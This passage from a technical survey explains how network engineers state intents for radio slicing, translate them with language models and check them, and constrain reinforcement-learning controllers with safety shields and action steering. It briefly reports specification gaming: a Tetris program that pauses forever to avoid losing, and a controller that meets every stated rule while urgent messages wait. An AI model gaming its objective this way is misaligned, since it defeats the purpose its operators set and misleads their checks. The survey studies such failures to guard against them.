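| At least 4 blocks for sensors, then weighted sum | 24 | 4 | 22 |

Maximizing the weighted sum leaves the sensors with no blocks. A block for video adds $0.4/28 = 0.0143$ to the sum and a block for sensors adds $0.1/8 = 0.0125$, so video gets every block it can use before the sensors get any. The sensors still get nothing if the engineer raises their weight to 0.11, but at 0.12 they get all eight blocks. A small error in a weight can therefore have a large effect, and she has no obvious way to tell by introspection whether 0.11 or 0.12 matches her priorities.

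The logarithm avoids this jump. It falls without limit as a slice's share approaches zero, so taking the last blocks from any slice lowers the total more than giving them to another slice could raise it. The standard allows both logarithmic and linear functions. According to the standard, quantities on different scales, such as milliseconds and megabits per second, may need converting to a common scale before they are added. In the example, the common scale is the share of each need that is met.

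Strict order is easier to understand and doesn't depend on exact weights. It does what the engineer asked on this evening, but it protects the sensors only while urgent traffic is moderate. If urgent messages needed 45 blocks, the sensors would get 5 and video none, and if they needed all 50, the sensors would get none either. "Do not starve" is better expressed as a minimum that applies before any ranking, although this somewhat reduces the other slices' performance.

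If the management system records only whether an intent is fulfilled, it treats 20 blocks and 5 blocks as equally bad for the broadcaster's video, since both are below the 28 it needs. Under a priority scheme, the system may discard the video intent. ETSI gives this as a reason to use utility functions, which let the system choose the better of two outcomes when neither is fully satisfactory.

### Expiry dates and authority

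Clemm and colleagues expect an intent to remain in effect unless someone states otherwise. That would be a mistake for the match, because the urgent slice would still hold 22 blocks the next morning. The 3GPP structure lets the engineer set a window that applies once or repeats daily, weekly or monthly, and ETSI mentions sporting events as a use. But a window that closes at 20:00 would remove the protection during extra time, when the crowd is still in the stadium. She could end the intent when an event occurs, such as a message from the stadium that the gates have closed, and add a fixed end time in case the message never arrives.

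Somebody also has to decide whose intent prevails. Under the 3GPP standard, customers, service providers and network operators can each state intents, and the system at one level may translate an intent into new ones for the level below. A customer who asks about an intent's side effects learns only how it would affect their own other intents, because customers are not supposed to know about each other's. The broadcaster therefore can't see that the emergency services are the reason its stream has too few blocks, and can't negotiate with them, so the network operator has to settle the matter. The operator also needs to control the priority scale, because customers who could set their own priorities freely would each have a reason to choose the highest.

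Clemm and colleagues recommend that only authenticated and authorised users be able to change intents. They also suggest a deeper level for intents that secure the network, which would override other intents where necessary and which nobody could modify through regular operations. A hard limit, such as a minimum for urgent messages, would suit this level, while the extra blocks for the match could remain a soft limit. Because an authorised person can still enter a harmful intent by mistake, Clemm and colleagues call for ways to detect abnormal behaviour and return automatically to an earlier safe state.

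### Translating sentences with a language model

Few engineers will want to write temporal logic on the evening of a match, but a language model can translate an engineer's sentence if it is also given a description of the permitted format. The 3GPP standard provides much of this description, because it lets a management system publish the objects and targets it supports and the values it accepts. In one framework that Lu and colleagues review, a language model acts as the network operator. The slower of the two control platforms in an open radio network provides strategic guidance, and the faster one carries out reactive control. This division suits a model that takes seconds to answer. Another work in their survey lists reward design as a possible use of language models, but a set of weights is harder for the engineer to review than a rule.

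A measure of accuracy for such a translator has to cover the whole intent, because one wrong entry can reverse the effect of the rule. The engineer's sentence needs ten entries: an object, a target name, a condition and a value for each of two expectations, plus a start and an end for the window. If a model got each entry right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

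The sentence may also contain too little information. *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents* (Haije, 2019) tested this with a simulated reconnaissance drone. Participants specified the constraints they wanted for the same kind of task in various contexts, and a model built from decision trees learned each participant's preferences. The model predicted the constraints with an average F1 score of 0.95 when it had information about the context and 0.60 when it did not. A score of 1 means that it found every constraint and added no wrong ones. This was a pilot with three participants and no language model, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the size of the drop suggests that people mean different constraints by the same command in different situations. A translator that receives only the words "keep urgent traffic fast" would have to guess which situation the engineer has in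 mind.

Several checks can catch errors before a rule takes effect. A *schema check* tests whether the translation has the right format and uses permitted names and values. A *feasibility check* tests whether the network could meet the intent and whether the intent conflicts with others. Under the 3GPP standard, the management system reports which targets are infeasible and why, and the engineer can request this check without activating anything. She can also ask for the best achievable value of a target, which the system may estimate by simulation. Finally, a program can *read the rule back* to her in plain language. Each check finds different errors, as some invented mistranslations show.

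| Error in the translation | Schema check | Feasibility check or simulation | Reading back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target name the system does not support | Finds it | Not reached | Not reached |
| 22 and 8 blocks assigned to the wrong slices | Misses it | Simulation shows a long urgent queue | Finds it |
| 20 MB instead of 20 kB | Misses it if the range allows it | Simulation shows that the limit never matters | Finds it if she notices the unit |
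| Window on the wrong date | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if she checks the date |
| Sensor requirement left out | Misses it | Misses it unless the simulation reports on sensors | Finds it if she notices the gap |

The errors in the last two rows are the most dangerous, because the resulting rule is well formed and feasible, and only the engineer can tell that it isn't what she intended. Clemm and colleagues therefore describe expressing intent as an iterative process in which the system refines the intent, prompts the user for missing details and has the user validate the result.

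The program must generate the text it reads back from the formal rule. If a language model paraphrases the engineer's original sentence instead, she will recognise her own words and approve them, whatever the rule contains. Concrete cases reveal more than a paraphrase. The program could show her that at 19:30 the rule allows a split of 20 blocks for video, 8 for sensors and 22 for urgent messages, but rejects a split of 28, 0 and 22. If it then shows that the rule allows both splits at 20:05, she will probably remember extra time.

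### Obeying the rule and missing the purpose

Even a correct translation that passes every check can fail, because the rule covers only part of what the engineer wants. Haije recalls a program that was penalized for losing at Tetris and learned to pause the game indefinitely. This satisfied the requirement not to lose but made the game pointless.

The same can happen during the match. Suppose one of the scheduling methods favours devices with good reception. A first-aid post behind a concrete stand has poor reception, and its 2 kB request for an ambulance waits for 90 seconds while the scheduler serves other devices. The urgent queue stays between 2 and 6 kB, far below the limit of 20 kB. The urgent slice has its 22 blocks and the sensors have their 8. All the rules hold, and the management system reports that the intent is fulfilled, even though the engineer asked for fast urgent traffic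 because of messages like this one.

The report offers no protection because it relies on the same measurement as the rule. ETSI acknowledges that the person who stated an intent may judge its fulfilment differently from the management system. To do so, she needs evidence from another source. She could have a device behind the stand send a test message every minute and record how long it takes to arrive. These times are a fairly independent measure of the service as long as nobody uses them to steer the controller.

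A better target, such as a limit on the age of the oldest waiting message, would also help. That limit would have exposed the delay after a second or two, whereas the length of the queue never did. This requires the network to record message ages, which the controller's existing indicators don't include.

She can also ask what the controller might sacrifice to meet her target. The 3GPP standard gives the example of an operator who asks for a 20% cut in energy use and sets no other target. The network could do this by covering a smaller area or serving fewer users, and the operator might accept neither. The standard therefore lets the management system present several ways of fulfilling an intent, with their expected side effects, so that the operator can choose among them or reject a choice the system has already made. The system can also, as an option, look for requirements that the operator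 hasn't stated. This could identify the need for coverage behind the stand, but the standard does not prescribe how systems fulfil intents internally, so the quality of these suggestions will depend on the vendor.

None of these remedies closes the gap completely. Haije notes that the number of constraints can explode in a complex environment, and that people don't always know precisely which constraints they want. Each new rule also makes it more likely that no solution satisfies them all. The engineer will do better to add rules for the most serious failures and to keep checking outcomes that none of her rules cover.

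## Blocking forbidden actions before they run

A program can check the engineer's minimum block counts by reading the proposal, but it has to look ahead to enforce her rule that the sensor queue fall below 1 kB at least once in every ten seconds. Suppose the queue has stood at 9 kB since the ten seconds began, and the largest share the other rules permit drains it by only 3 kB per second. The sensors then need that share from the seventh second. If the controller, which decides twice a second, proposes a small share at that point, the rule isn't broken until the tenth second, but no later proposal can bring the queue below 1 kB in time.

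A shield for this rule has to block the proposal at the seventh second. To do so, it needs a list of the situations in which a violation has not yet occurred but can no longer be avoided.

### Finding the situations that are already lost

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute such a list before the controller runs. Their method needs a safety rule in temporal logic and an *abstraction*, a coarse finite-state model that covers everything the real system might do. A program combines the two into a game in which, at each step, the environment picks the next observation and then the controller picks an action. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule.

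The program starts with the set $F$ of game states in which the rule still holds, and shrinks it in passes:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows $g$ after observation $l$ and action $a$. Each pass removes the states from which the environment can force the game into a state outside the current set. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the *winning region*, from which the controller can always follow the rule. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in $W$.

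Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The worst case for an overflow is 2 litres per second flowing in and nothing flowing out. In whole litres, the passes remove these situations:

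| Pass | Level | Valve must stay open for | Why the situation is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 or 99 | 1 more second | The level can reach 100 |
| 2 | 96 or 97 | 2 more seconds | It can reach 98 or 99 with 1 second left |
| 3 | 94 or 95 | 3 more seconds | It can reach 96 or 97 with 2 seconds left |

The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. If the valve were opened at 94 litres, the level would be at most 96 litres a second later, but if the inflow stayed high, nobody could stop the tank from overflowing two seconds after that. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can leave while the valve stays shut.

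Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds as long as the real tank behaves as the abstraction permits. They also prove that the shield has the greatest *permissiveness* the abstraction allows, meaning that it leaves as much of the controller's acceptable behaviour untouched as it can. For every action the shield blocks, some system that fits the abstraction could break the rule after that action, whatever the controller did next. A coarse abstraction can still make the shield too strict. If the inlet never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 or 95 litres is safe, but the shield forbids it.

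### Masking the choice or correcting it

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses. If it acts before, it gives the controller an *action mask*, a list that marks which actions are available, and the controller chooses among those. Suppose a controller assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three splits, and the mask removes the first. The probabilities of the other two then rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If the shield acts after, it lets allowed actions through and replaces forbidden ones.

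*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that adds masking or correction to common training tools. Masking works only with learning algorithms that accept a mask, whereas correction works with any controller, including a finished one that nobody can retrain. Correction is therefore the natural choice at the engineer's interception point, and it also gives her a record of every proposal the shield replaced. A mask can constrain the controller just as tightly, but the override rate stays at zero unless the software also logs what the controller would have chosen without the mask.

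Correction requires a rule for choosing the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues use a fixed allowed action or, if the controller supplies a ranking, the highest-ranked allowed one. Another common rule is *projection*, which picks the allowed action nearest to the proposal $\tilde a$:

$$P(s, \tilde a) = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a - \tilde a \rVert$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$. The result depends on how one measures distance. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, counts how many settings differ. The table compares this with two other measures for the proposal of 38, 4 and 8 blocks, when the engineer's only rule is her standing minimum of twelve for urgent messages.

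| Replacement (video / sensors / urgent) | Settings changed | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 / 4 / 12 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 36 / 2 / 12 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 38 / 0 / 12 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 0 / 4 / 46 | 2 | 76 | 2,888 |

The engineer would probably want the first replacement, which takes four blocks from video and leaves the sensors alone. It ties with a replacement that gives video nothing if we count changed settings, and with one that gives the sensors nothing if we add up the changes. Minimizing the squared changes selects a split that halves the sensors' share. Projection keeps the result close to what the controller proposed, which may be far from what the engineer wants. Choosing replacements by their recorded effects avoids this problem but requires a stated intent and past experience.

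### When a rule permits some risk

The shield for the tank blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. In a radio network, the same rule would block almost every action, because a burst of traffic can lengthen the urgent queue after any split. The engineer might instead accept a small probability that the queue exceeds its limit during the match.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines what shields can achieve under such a limit. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The obvious approach, which Pranger and Könighofer's software uses, is to calculate each action's risk assuming the controller behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and to block the action if that risk exceeds a threshold.

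Individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, a system passes through two choices and then a final step with an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. At each choice, the risky option adds another 10% chance. With a limit of 20%, the first risky option passes, because the risk is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ if everything afterwards is safe. The second passes for the same reason. A controller that takes both has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$.

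Heck and colleagues prove that even a perfect memory of the risks the controller has already taken is not enough for a shield. Their proof uses a system that moves to a left or a right branch with probability 0.5 each. Each branch offers a safe action and a risky one that always leads to disaster. The total probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5, so a controller that takes the risky action on only one branch stays within the limit, but taking it on both makes disaster certain.

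No shield can keep every controller within the limit without ever interfering with one that is already within it. If a controller takes the risky action on both branches, the shield must interfere on at least one of them, say the left, to keep it within the limit. A second controller takes the risky action on the left and the safe one on the right, so it is already within the limit. On the left, the shield receives the same history and proposed action from both controllers, so it interferes with the second one too. The same argument applies with the branches swapped if the shield interferes on the right.

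The proof works because the total risk depends on what the controller would have done on the branch that did not occur, and the shield observes only the branch that occurred. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the conflict disappears and the original construction provides both guarantees.

### Three ways to settle for less

Since a shield cannot have both guarantees in full, Heck and colleagues describe designs that give up part of one. They base the *optimistic shield* on the assumption that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that did not occur. It adds up the extra risk taken so far,

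$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr)$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of having reached step $k$ by this route, $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk from that state, and $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1})$ is the lowest achievable risk after the controller's choice $d_{k+1}$. The shield permits choices until the sum exceeds the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the two-branch system, the risky action on the left adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, which is just permitted. So is the risky action on the right.

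The *pessimistic shield* rests on the opposite assumption, that the controller would have done the worst possible thing everywhere else. It permits a risky action only after the controller has accumulated enough credit through safe ones. In the two-branch system, the controller has no credit when it reaches either branch, so the shield blocks the risky action on both.

A *saturated shield* stays within the limit but would break it by permitting any further policy. There are usually many such shields, and they differ in where they permit the risk.

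| Shield | Risky action on the left | Risky action on the right | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Permitted | Permitted | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Saturated (one of many) | Permitted | Blocked | 0.5 |

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but give no method for computing one directly. They approach one step by step, starting with the strict classical shield and going through a log of the controller's choices. They add each choice only if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield permits is still within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. In the two-branch system, the risky action that comes first uses up the whole allowance, so the other stays blocked. An engineer who builds a shield this way should put the risks she most wants to permit first.

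The method also works without a log, by adding choices while the controller is in use, but it can update the shield only between runs. If the shield updated itself during a run, it would permit the risky action on whichever branch the run reached. Both risky actions would then be available, and the total risk would rise to 1.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks, with three controllers and three risk limits for each, giving 36 combinations. One controller ignored safety, one was trained to be cautious and one acted at random. The table shows the smaller of two drone-delivery tasks, with the controller that ignored safety and a risk limit of 0.2.

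| Shield | Probability of disaster | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Each action judged separately | 0.240 | about 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Built between runs | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.054 | 23.9% |

The shield built from a log permitted three times as many actions as the classical shield and used the whole risk allowance. Judging each action separately had no effect here, and it exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical shield, and the optimistic shield did no better than judging actions separately.

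The gains were much smaller in other settings. With a limit of 0.01, the log-based shield permitted 21.8% of the same controller's actions, barely more than the classical shield, so an engineer with a very low tolerance for risk would gain little from the more elaborate method. For the random controller on this task, the log-based shield made no difference at any limit, probably because a random controller seldom repeats a history that the shield has learned to permit.

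### A one-step shield for a power grid

Malik's power-grid study uses a much simpler shield. The controller operates a simulated transmission grid by disconnecting lines or doing nothing. A line's loading is the ratio of its current use to its thermal limit. The shield simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would leave a line overloaded. Each run lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the grid collapses.

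| Controller | Conditions | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | Normal | 164.3 | 0.92 | |
| Learned, shielded | Normal | 187.6 | 0.89 | |
| Random, shielded | Normal | 102.1 | 0.96 | |
| Learned, no shield | Line outage | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, shielded | Line outage | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, shielded | Line outage | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

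Under normal conditions the shield helped the learned controller survive longer. The random controller with the same shield did far worse than the learned controller without it, so avoiding overloads one step ahead is not enough to run a grid. A one-step check would also let the tank's valve open at 94 litres. Malik accepts that slowly spreading overloads require a longer simulation.

The shield's results were more mixed in the outage tests. It tripled the learned controller's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the limit the shield was meant to enforce. An outage can overload the remaining lines before the controller acts, and rejecting bad actions does not undo that overload. The shield also rejected about 15% of the controller's proposals.

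The best results came from a two-level controller, in which the learned part picks from a short list of broad actions. Its shield intervened about once in 800 steps, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller itself. Malik did not report how this controller performed under outages without the shield, which would have settled the question. On a larger grid, all four versions survived all 200 steps, including the plain unshielded controller. Adding a shield to that controller raised its peak loading from 0.88 to 0.91.

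This single-author simulation study reports averages over 20 or 30 runs in the smaller-grid tests, but not how much the runs varied. It also describes the shield inconsistently. It gives the overload limit as both 1.0 and 0.98, and it says in one place that the shield replaces a rejected action with the nearest allowed one and in another that the shield does nothing instead. The shield made its predictions with the same simulator that produced the test results, an advantage no real operator has. Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast and reliable approximation.

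### When the model is wrong

A shield guarantees safety only while the system behaves as the shield's model allows. If a worn inlet delivers 2.5 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 7.5 litres before the valve may close again, and the tank overflows even though the shield allowed every action. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, because the inflow is outside the range that the abstraction permits.

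Models of systems that involve chance need probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that probably contains the true value. The interval narrows with more data. For an action that has led to no violations, the upper end of the 95% interval for its risk is 31% after 10 trials, 3.6% after 100 and 0.02% after 20,000.

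Their shield keeps a *risk budget* $y$, the probability of violation that is still acceptable. With each action $a$, the controller must also declare a budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might follow. For a single definite action, the shield requires

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\,[v(s')] \le y$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every set of probabilities that fits the intervals. The average budget must stay within the current one even for the worst of these.

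In Heck and colleagues' two-branch system, a controller that wants to take the risky action on the left declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right. If both branches are known to have a probability of 0.5, the average budget is 0.5 and the shield permits the plan. If the left branch's probability is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case average is 0.6, which is too high, so the controller has to declare a smaller budget. With a budget of 0.83 for the left, it may take the risky action there 83% of the time.

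Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe and that, under certain conditions, the shield barely reduces a safe policy's reward. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the shield receives the declared budgets, which show what the controller plans for the branch that does not occur. The controller must supply these budgets. The controller that divides the 50 blocks outputs only block counts and schedulers, so the engineer would have to change that controller to use this shield.

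In tests on simulated media streaming and two games, the robust shields kept the required safety level, and their reward rose towards that of a shield with perfect knowledge as the data grew. Shields that treated estimates as exact often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could be built. Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes for each of three trained controllers per setting, so the proof supports the guarantee more strongly than the experiments do.

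The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. An engineer cannot safely do that on a live network. The intervals also cover only sampling error, so if she collected the data on ordinary evenings, the true probabilities during a match may lie outside them.

Another response is to revise the model as new data arrive. If measurements established that the inlet never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, a revised shield could permit opening the valve at up to 95 litres. If they showed that it can deliver 2.5, the limit would have to be 92. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming-language framework for adapting shields. Heck and colleagues also mention methods that learn to separate safe from unsafe actions, or that learn a safety model while the controller trains.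 They say such methods can be combined with their shields to give provable safety if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Without that guarantee, data from a quiet week could make the shield more permissive just before the match.

### What a small model leaves out

Using a finished shield is fast. Even the slowest shield in Heck and colleagues' comparison answered about 700 queries per second, or one every 1.4 milliseconds, and the slicing controller makes a decision only every half-second. Building a shield is harder because the number of states grows quickly. Averaging the three indicators for each of the three slices and sorting each average into five bands would give $5^9$, or about 2 million, states. With 35,802 possible actions in each, a program would have to assess about 70 billion state-action pairs. The largest task in Heck and colleagues' tests had 87,000 states, and Pranger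 and Könighofer say that their software handles only small state spaces.

The usual solution is to model only what the rule mentions. A shield that divides the urgent and sensor queues into 20 bands each has to track only 400 combinations, plus a timer for the ten-second rule. Someone still has to write this model and show that it covers the real network's behaviour. Pranger and Könighofer automate this work only for grid-world games.

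A small model also limits which rules the engineer can state. A shield that models only the lengths of two queues leaves out reception behind the concrete stand, so it would permit every action that keeps the first-aid post waiting. Its mathematical guarantee would still hold, because it covers only the rule the engineer stated.

### When no action is allowed

If the model is correct and the system starts in the winning region, the shield always has at least one action to allow. Events outside the model can leave it with none. For example, if the energy-saving application cuts the channel to 25 blocks while the match rules require 22 for urgent messages and 8 for sensors, every possible split breaks a rule.

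Pranger and Könighofer call a state "dangerous" if every action in it exceeds the risk threshold. In such a state, their software permits only the actions with the lowest risk. This works if the shield calculates a risk for each action, but an action can only meet or break a rule about block counts. The engineer therefore has to state in advance which requirement to relax first, for example by keeping 22 blocks for urgent messages and leaving 3 for the sensors.

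A fixed fallback such as "do nothing" can fail in these situations. After a line outage, doing nothing may leave the other lines overloaded, and keeping the previous split of 50 blocks is impossible when only 25 remain. The shield could also alert the engineer or hand over to a backup controller, but it still has to choose an action every half-second until one of them takes over.

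## Replacing an action with one that serves the intent

A shield blocks forbidden actions but lets every permitted one through, even though some permitted ways to split the 50 blocks serve the engineer's intent much better than others. Action steering compares the permitted actions and picks one that serves the intent better. This requires an estimate of what each alternative would do, which both EXPLORA and SymbXRL base on what happened when the controller chose the same action before.

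### EXPLORA's algorithm, line by line

When the controller proposes an action $a_t$, EXPLORA looks up its node in the graph of past actions. It takes the average of each performance indicator recorded there, written $b(a_t)$, and puts these averages into the reward formula. The first line of the algorithm compares this expected reward with the average reward $\bar r_O$ that the controller has earned over the last $O$ steps:

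$$r(b(a_t)) < \bar r_O$$

Fiandrino and colleagues tried windows of 10 and 20 steps. What happens next depends on which of three strategies the operator has selected.

| Strategy | Looks for a substitute when the expected reward is | Best candidate | Substitutes it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-reward | Below the recent average | Highest expected reward | Its reward is higher than the proposal's |
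| Min-reward | Not below the recent average | Lowest expected reward | Its reward is lower than the proposal's |
| Improve bitrate | Below the recent average | Highest average bitrate | Its bitrate is higher than the proposal's |

If the condition in the second column is not met, EXPLORA forwards the proposal. Otherwise it collects candidates, starting with the action from the previous step rather than the proposed one, and adds every action that an arrow in the graph connects to that previous action. Fiandrino and colleagues searched only one arrow away to show what steering could achieve with a limited choice of actions. The published algorithm doesn't cover a proposed action that is new and so has no record to look up.

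In the following example, the controller favours video, with the same weights as before (0.8, 0.1 and −0.1). Its previous action was 36, 3 and 11 blocks, and it now proposes 38, 4 and 8. Its recent average reward is 0.69. All the indicator values are invented.

| Split (video / sensors / urgent) | Bitrate | Packets | Queue | Reward, video first | Reward, urgent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 / 4 / 8 (proposal) | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 | −0.45 |
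| 36 / 3 / 11 (previous action) | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| 40 / 4 / 6 (neighbour) | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.53 |
| 30 / 5 / 15 (neighbour) | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The proposal's expected reward of 0.67 is below 0.69, so EXPLORA looks for a substitute. "Max-reward" picks 36, 3 and 11, which shortens the urgent queue considerably with almost no loss to video. "Improve bitrate" picks 40, 4 and 6, which leaves urgent messages with even fewer blocks than the controller proposed.

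Neither strategy picks the engineer's preferred split of 30, 5 and 15. Max-reward uses the controller's own reward, so it can correct choices that score poorly on that reward, but it cannot serve an intent that conflicts with it. The engineer would have to score the candidates with her own weights. Her split scores highest under the urgent-first weights in the last column. She would also need to place the shield after the steering step, because the split of 36, 3 and 11 violates her standing minimum of twelve blocks for urgent messages and EXPLORA's algorithm does not check for this.

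### What the three strategies achieved

Fiandrino and colleagues tested steering in 30-minute runs on the network emulator, with six users at first and five later. Steering raised the median bitrate by 4% and the bitrate in the tail of the distribution by 10%. The unsteered controllers had the same additional training on the emulator, so this training does not explain the difference. The "improve bitrate" strategy was more aggressive than "max-reward", as expected, because it ignores the other slices. These figures date from 2023 and were measured under emulated radio conditions.

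The reported result for min-reward seems to conflict with the published reward formula. Fiandrino and colleagues intended this strategy for the controller that favours urgent messages, and they report that it greatly reduced the longest urgent queues with little change in bitrate. But their formula gives the urgent queue a negative weight, so a lower reward should usually mean a longer queue. In the example, min-reward with the urgent-first weights would choose 40, 4 and 6, the worst split for urgent messages. The experiments may have used a different sign convention from the formula. An engineer who implements the strategy should check the sign convention first, because an error would steer the network away from her intent.

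The trigger is also very sensitive. Any controller's rewards vary around their own average, so roughly half its proposals may fall below that average even if the controller is excellent. For max-reward, Fiandrino and colleagues report action changes of 63% with a window of 10 and 59% with a window of 20, but they don't make clear what these are percentages of. If these are shares of all decisions, the steering algorithm overrides the controller more than half the time. However, it rarely replaced the same action more than three times, so it did not effectively ban particular actions.

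A deeper problem is that EXPLORA averages each action's record over all traffic conditions. These averages can make the better split look worse, as in the invented record of quiet and heavy traffic. An algorithm meant to shorten the urgent queue could therefore replace fifteen blocks with eight during the match.

### Matching the situation first

SymbXRL avoids some of this confusion by comparing only actions taken in similar situations. It translates the current state into logical terms and searches its records for earlier states with similar terms. The candidates, $\mathcal{A}(s_t)$, are the actions the controller took in those states plus the one it proposes now. If the operator has stated a rule, SymbXRL discards the candidates that break it. It then picks the one that earned the most:

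$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s_t)} r(s_t, a)$$

Duttagupta and colleagues tested steering on the controller that chooses which of seven users a base station serves. The station has many antennas and can serve several users at once, but users from different groups may interfere with each other. The controller's reward combines efficient use of the spectrum with fairness among users. In ten test episodes with fast-moving users and no direct line of sight to the antennas, steering raised the median cumulative reward by 11.76%. Metis, an earlier tool that imitates a controller with a decision tree, raised it by 0.07%.

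The steered controller served more users of the main group at once and more often left out another group altogether, which reduced interference. When steering started later in an episode, the gains were smaller because less time remained, but they varied less because SymbXRL had more records to choose from.

In another test of steering, Duttagupta and colleagues compared two ways to enforce a rule that barred the controller from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. Direct deletion removes user 6 from the controller's choice and changes nothing else. If the controller had chosen users 1, 4 and 6, the base station would serve only 1 and 4, leaving capacity unused. SymbXRL instead searches similar past states for sets the controller served without user 6, perhaps 1, 4 and 5, and repeats the one that earned the highest reward. Deletion quickly lowered the cumulative reward below that of the unrestricted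 controller, while replacement raised it above.

The rule may still have lowered the reward. Steering already raised the reward without any rule, so replacement may have gained more from better choices than it lost from excluding user 6. To measure the rule's effect, replacement should be compared with a steered controller that has no rule. The test does support having the mechanism choose a new complete action when an engineer forbids part of one, because the controller selected the parts to work together.

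### Testing the claimed gains

Duttagupta and colleagues do not state how they computed the reward after a substitution. They may well have recalculated it, since they ran the controller on recorded channel measurements, from which a simulator can calculate the reward for any set of users. If they instead used the reward recorded in the similar past state, part of the gain would come from choosing records that were high by chance. Suppose five actions each earn 0.70 on average in some situation, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each has one past record. The highest of the five records will average about 0.76, so using it as the steered controller's reward would show a gain of 8% when nothing had improved. EXPLORA's smaller gains don't have this problem, because the emulator carried out the substituted actions and Fiandrino and colleagues measured the resulting bitrates.

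Similar terms can also hide differences between situations. For this controller, SymbXRL describes each group by its average channel quality and average amount of data sent, but each action is defined for individual users. If users 1 and 2 had the good channels last time and users 3 and 4 have them now, the group average may be the same, and SymbXRL could repeat an action that no longer suits the users.

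Both tools also compare actions by their immediate results. Suppose one split gives a reward of 0.8 now but builds up a queue that reduces the next reward to 0.4, while another gives 0.7 in both steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first split's total is $0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 1.16$ and the second's is $0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 1.33$. A well-trained controller would choose the second split, but the steering algorithm would replace it with the first. This probably matters less for the controller that Duttagupta and colleagues steered, since its choice of users affects only some of the measurements it receives next, whereas a controller that divides blocks between slices affects all of them. SymbXRL's steering results do not cover the slicing controller, so the engineer shouldn't expect a 12% gain on her network.

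Part of the gain may exist only because the controller was poorly trained. SymbXRL can only repeat choices the controller has already made, so a gain of 12% means that the controller had better actions available and did not use them reliably. Duttagupta and colleagues also steered versions of the controller from earlier in its training. A steered version trained for 68 episodes outperformed the unsteered version trained for 205, which would save 13 hours and 41 minutes of training. They see this as a way to shorten training, which is reasonable, but it also suggests that the controller improved less over the last 137 episodes than it could from a search of its own records. One of the two learning methods they examined produced a controller that spread its choices widely. Steering such a controller helps partly by removing randomness, which its developers could also do by always taking its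 most probable action.

If SymbXRL finds no similar state when it is maximising reward, it can keep the controller's proposal, which is always a candidate. But the paper gives no procedure for cases where the proposal breaks the engineer's rule and no recorded action obeys that rule. This would happen in the first hospital alarm test if the controller had never given urgent messages as many blocks as the test needs.

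### Correction in two stages

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DeRAN, a system that replaces a neural controller with readable formulas. DeRAN corrects a proposed action in two stages and uses past actions more selectively, looking up an old decision only when it predicts a problem.

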